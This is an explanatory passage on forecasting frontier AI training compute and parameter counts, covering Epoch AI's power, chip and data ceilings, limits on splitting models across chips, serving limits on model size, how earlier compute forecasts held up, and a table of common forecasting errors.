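Evidence on sparsity is mixed. Microsoft AI (2026) describes MAI-Thinking-1 as having 35 billion active parameters out of 1 trillion, or one in 29, and Kimi K3 is almost as sparse. In the discussion under *My picture of the present in AI*, one side argues that developers with little training compute add inactive parameters because they can't make good use of many active ones, and that companies with more compute would choose denser models. The other side points to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which is small enough to serve easily but activates only about 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters. This is a good counterexample, but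 a small model built to run cheaply may not resemble a flagship.

A forecaster should predict active parameters first, because the two sets of assumptions give counts that differ by only a factor of 1.5 at 2e28 FLOP. The forecast for total parameters needs a range spanning about a factor of ten by 2031.

### Checking the ceilings

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that runs of 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by then, if companies were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. The study estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow:

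| Constraint | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest run |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 1e28–3e29 FLOP |
| Power across linked sites | 2–45 GW | 2e28–2e30 FLOP |
| Chips for training | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 1e29–5e30 FLOP |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28–2e32 FLOP |
| Latency | | 3e30–1e32 FLOP |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first and chips second. It started from Llama 3 405B, which needed 27 megawatts to train. A run of 2e29 FLOP is about 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last 3 times as long. Together these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the larger run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3 405B, or 6 gigawatts.

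Evidence since then mostly supports the study. Its central estimate for one company's training run across linked sites in 2030 was 8 GW, close to Nesov's newer estimate of 7 GW. Nesov's estimate of the compute is only half as large, mainly because Epoch AI assumed longer runs. Epoch AI now finds that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, so large sites for 2030 don't have to be under construction yet.

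Chip supply looks less restrictive than it did. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. If shipments grow 2.5-fold a year, Broadcom would ship the equivalent of about 50 million per quarter by early 2030 (own calculation). Nesov's and Epoch AI's data estimates are also closer than they seem, because training on Nesov's 200 trillion unique tokens 3.9 times gives a total of 780 trillion, which is within Epoch AI's range.

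Money could limit growth before any of these do. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects spending, price-performance and run length separately, with utilisation held between 20% and 60%. In its three scenarios, the largest training cluster in 2030 costs $30 billion, $200 billion or $1 trillion. Under its median assumptions about hardware and run length, those budgets buy roughly 4e28, 3e29 and 1.4e30 FLOP (own calculations). Epoch AI first set the middle figure at $300 billion, but lowered it after adding up the electricity that all the projected models would need, which is the kind of check required in the sixth step.

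The next table adds the ceilings on splitting, and gives the first year in which each path reaches them.

| Ceiling | FLOP | Trend (own calculation) | Nesov's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation cliff, dense model on 8-chip H100 servers | 2e28 | 2028 | 2028 |
| Utilisation cliff, 72-chip racks, 50 GB per second between racks | 2e29 | 2030 | 2031 |
| Power at one 5 GW campus | 3e29 | 2030 | After 2031 |
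| Power across linked sites, highest estimate | 2e30 | 2031 | After 2031 |
| Utilisation cliff, 72-chip racks, 100 GB per second between racks | 3e30 | 2032 | After 2031 |
| Latency limit, batch of 4 million tokens | 2e31 | 2033 | After 2031 |

The H100 row matters little in practice, because the largest runs will mostly use newer racks by the time either path reaches that limit. On Nesov's path, no limit on splitting matters until about 2031, and faster links or larger batches would delay even that one. On the trend path, power becomes a constraint before latency does.

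Serving limits model size more tightly than training does. Nesov's forecast of a 240-trillion-parameter model in 2028 relied on Nvidia's Kyber racks, which will now reportedly arrive in 2028, too late for a large build-out that year. Ordinary Rubin racks can serve at most 83 trillion parameters at 80 tokens per second, and would run the 240-trillion-parameter model at about 35 tokens per second (own calculation by Nesov's method). The developer could accept that speed, spread experts across racks, or make the model less sparse. With one parameter in eight active and the same data shortage, 2e28 FLOP gives a model of 75 trillion parameters (own calculation), just under the 83 trillion limit.

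Nesov expects systems by 2031 that could serve models with 1.7–2.9 quadrillion parameters. That is enough for the 1.4 quadrillion parameters on the build-out path, but not for the 8.6 quadrillion on the trend path.

### How earlier forecasts did

OpenAI's 2018 analysis found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months. That rate can be tested against later runs in Epoch AI's dated list of models. The largest run on the list at the time of the analysis was an image model from May 2018, at 8.7e21 FLOP. Sevilla and colleagues estimated in 2022 that compute grew fourfold a year, and a test of that rate can start from Google's FLAN, from September 2021.

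| Rate | Starting run | Date tested | Extrapolated (own calculation) | Largest listed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.4 months | 8.7e21 | September 2021 | 3e25 | 2e24 |
| Doubling every 3.4 months | 8.7e21 | July 2025 | 3.7e29 | 5e26 |
| Fourfold a year | 2e24 | July 2025 | 4.2e26 | 5e26 |

Extrapolating the 2018 rate overestimated training compute by a factor of 15 after about three years and 750 after seven. Actual growth over those seven years was 4.6-fold a year (own calculation). The 2018 rate came from a period when researchers were moving from a few GPUs to hundreds, a move they could make only once. Extrapolating the 2022 rate was nearly right, but over a shorter period.

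In late 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that data movement would start to lower utilisation at about 1e28 FLOP, which training compute would reach in roughly three years if it grew 4.2-fold a year. Two years later, that timing still looks good. The trend reaches 1e28 FLOP in the second half of 2027, and Nesov's path reaches it between the 2027 and 2028 models.

The claim about data movement will probably fail as a prediction for 2027. It assumed H100 servers, and both 72-chip racks and the larger batches already in use raise the ceiling. But Erdil and Schneider-Joseph made the claim conditional on current technology, and noted that specialised links already on sale could allow runs about 100 times larger. Their other date, for a hard latency barrier at about 1e31 FLOP in roughly seven years, is too far off to assess.

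### Trusting the trend or modelling the limits

Some forecasters conclude from this record that engineers always overcome a limit before it matters. Sharding got around memory limits, racks replaced small servers, and training compute kept growing more than fourfold a year throughout. A 2018 forecast based on the limits of a single chip would have missed nearly all the growth that followed. Epoch AI reports that simple extrapolation worked fairly well in tests, even five years ahead.

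The opposing view is that those gains can't be repeated. A developer can move from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, extend a run from three months to nine, or raise its share of the world's chips from 12% to 50% only once. A steady trend may therefore reflect only a series of one-time gains. Growth has also fallen from about tenfold a year, the rate implied by the 2018 doubling time, to under fivefold, which counts against the claim that limits never slow growth.

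Engineers can raise the limits on splitting models across chips fairly quickly with better links, software and training methods, and the recent record gives no reason to expect those limits to stop growth before 2028. But utilisation and a company's share of world chip supply can't pass 100%, and power and factories take years to expand. The trend is therefore a reasonable guide for about two years, after which forecasts should give more weight to the separate factors and their limits.

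Forecasters who model limits can also err by assuming that today's list of possible improvements is complete. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph thought better links might increase the largest run by at most a factor of 100, after which progress would depend on larger batches and shallower models. Nobody has shown how large batches or how shallow models can get at that scale, so those ceilings should have error bars of at least a factor of ten.

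### Common errors

Most mistakes in these forecasts leave a visible trace in the numbers:

| Error | How it shows (own calculations) |
|---|---|
| Adding a separate growth rate for parallelism | Implied utilisation passes 100%. At an extra 1.3-fold a year from 40%, this takes three and a half years. |
| Mixing number formats | The result is off by a factor of about 2, or 4.4 on Rubin chips, where the gap between 16-bit and 8-bit speed is wider. |
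| Using total parameters in the compute formula | Compute comes out 8 to 30 times too high for a sparse model. |
| Fitting one line through dense and sparse models | Model size surges while training compute falls. |
| Treating a company's flagship as its largest run | The trend seems to reverse, as with GPT-5. |
| Giving a company's whole computing capacity to one run | The run uses 10 GW in a year when Nesov expects 3. |
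| Letting run length grow without limit | A three-month run in 2026 becomes a 16-month run in 2031. |
| Letting one company outgrow world supply indefinitely | Its share of the world's AI compute passes 100%. |
| Applying an old ceiling to new hardware | The forecast has growth stopping at 2e28 FLOP, the cliff for H100 servers, in a year when developers train on racks. |
| Inferring model size from compute, then citing it as evidence that size follows compute | The fit is almost perfect, and none of the sizes come from developers. |
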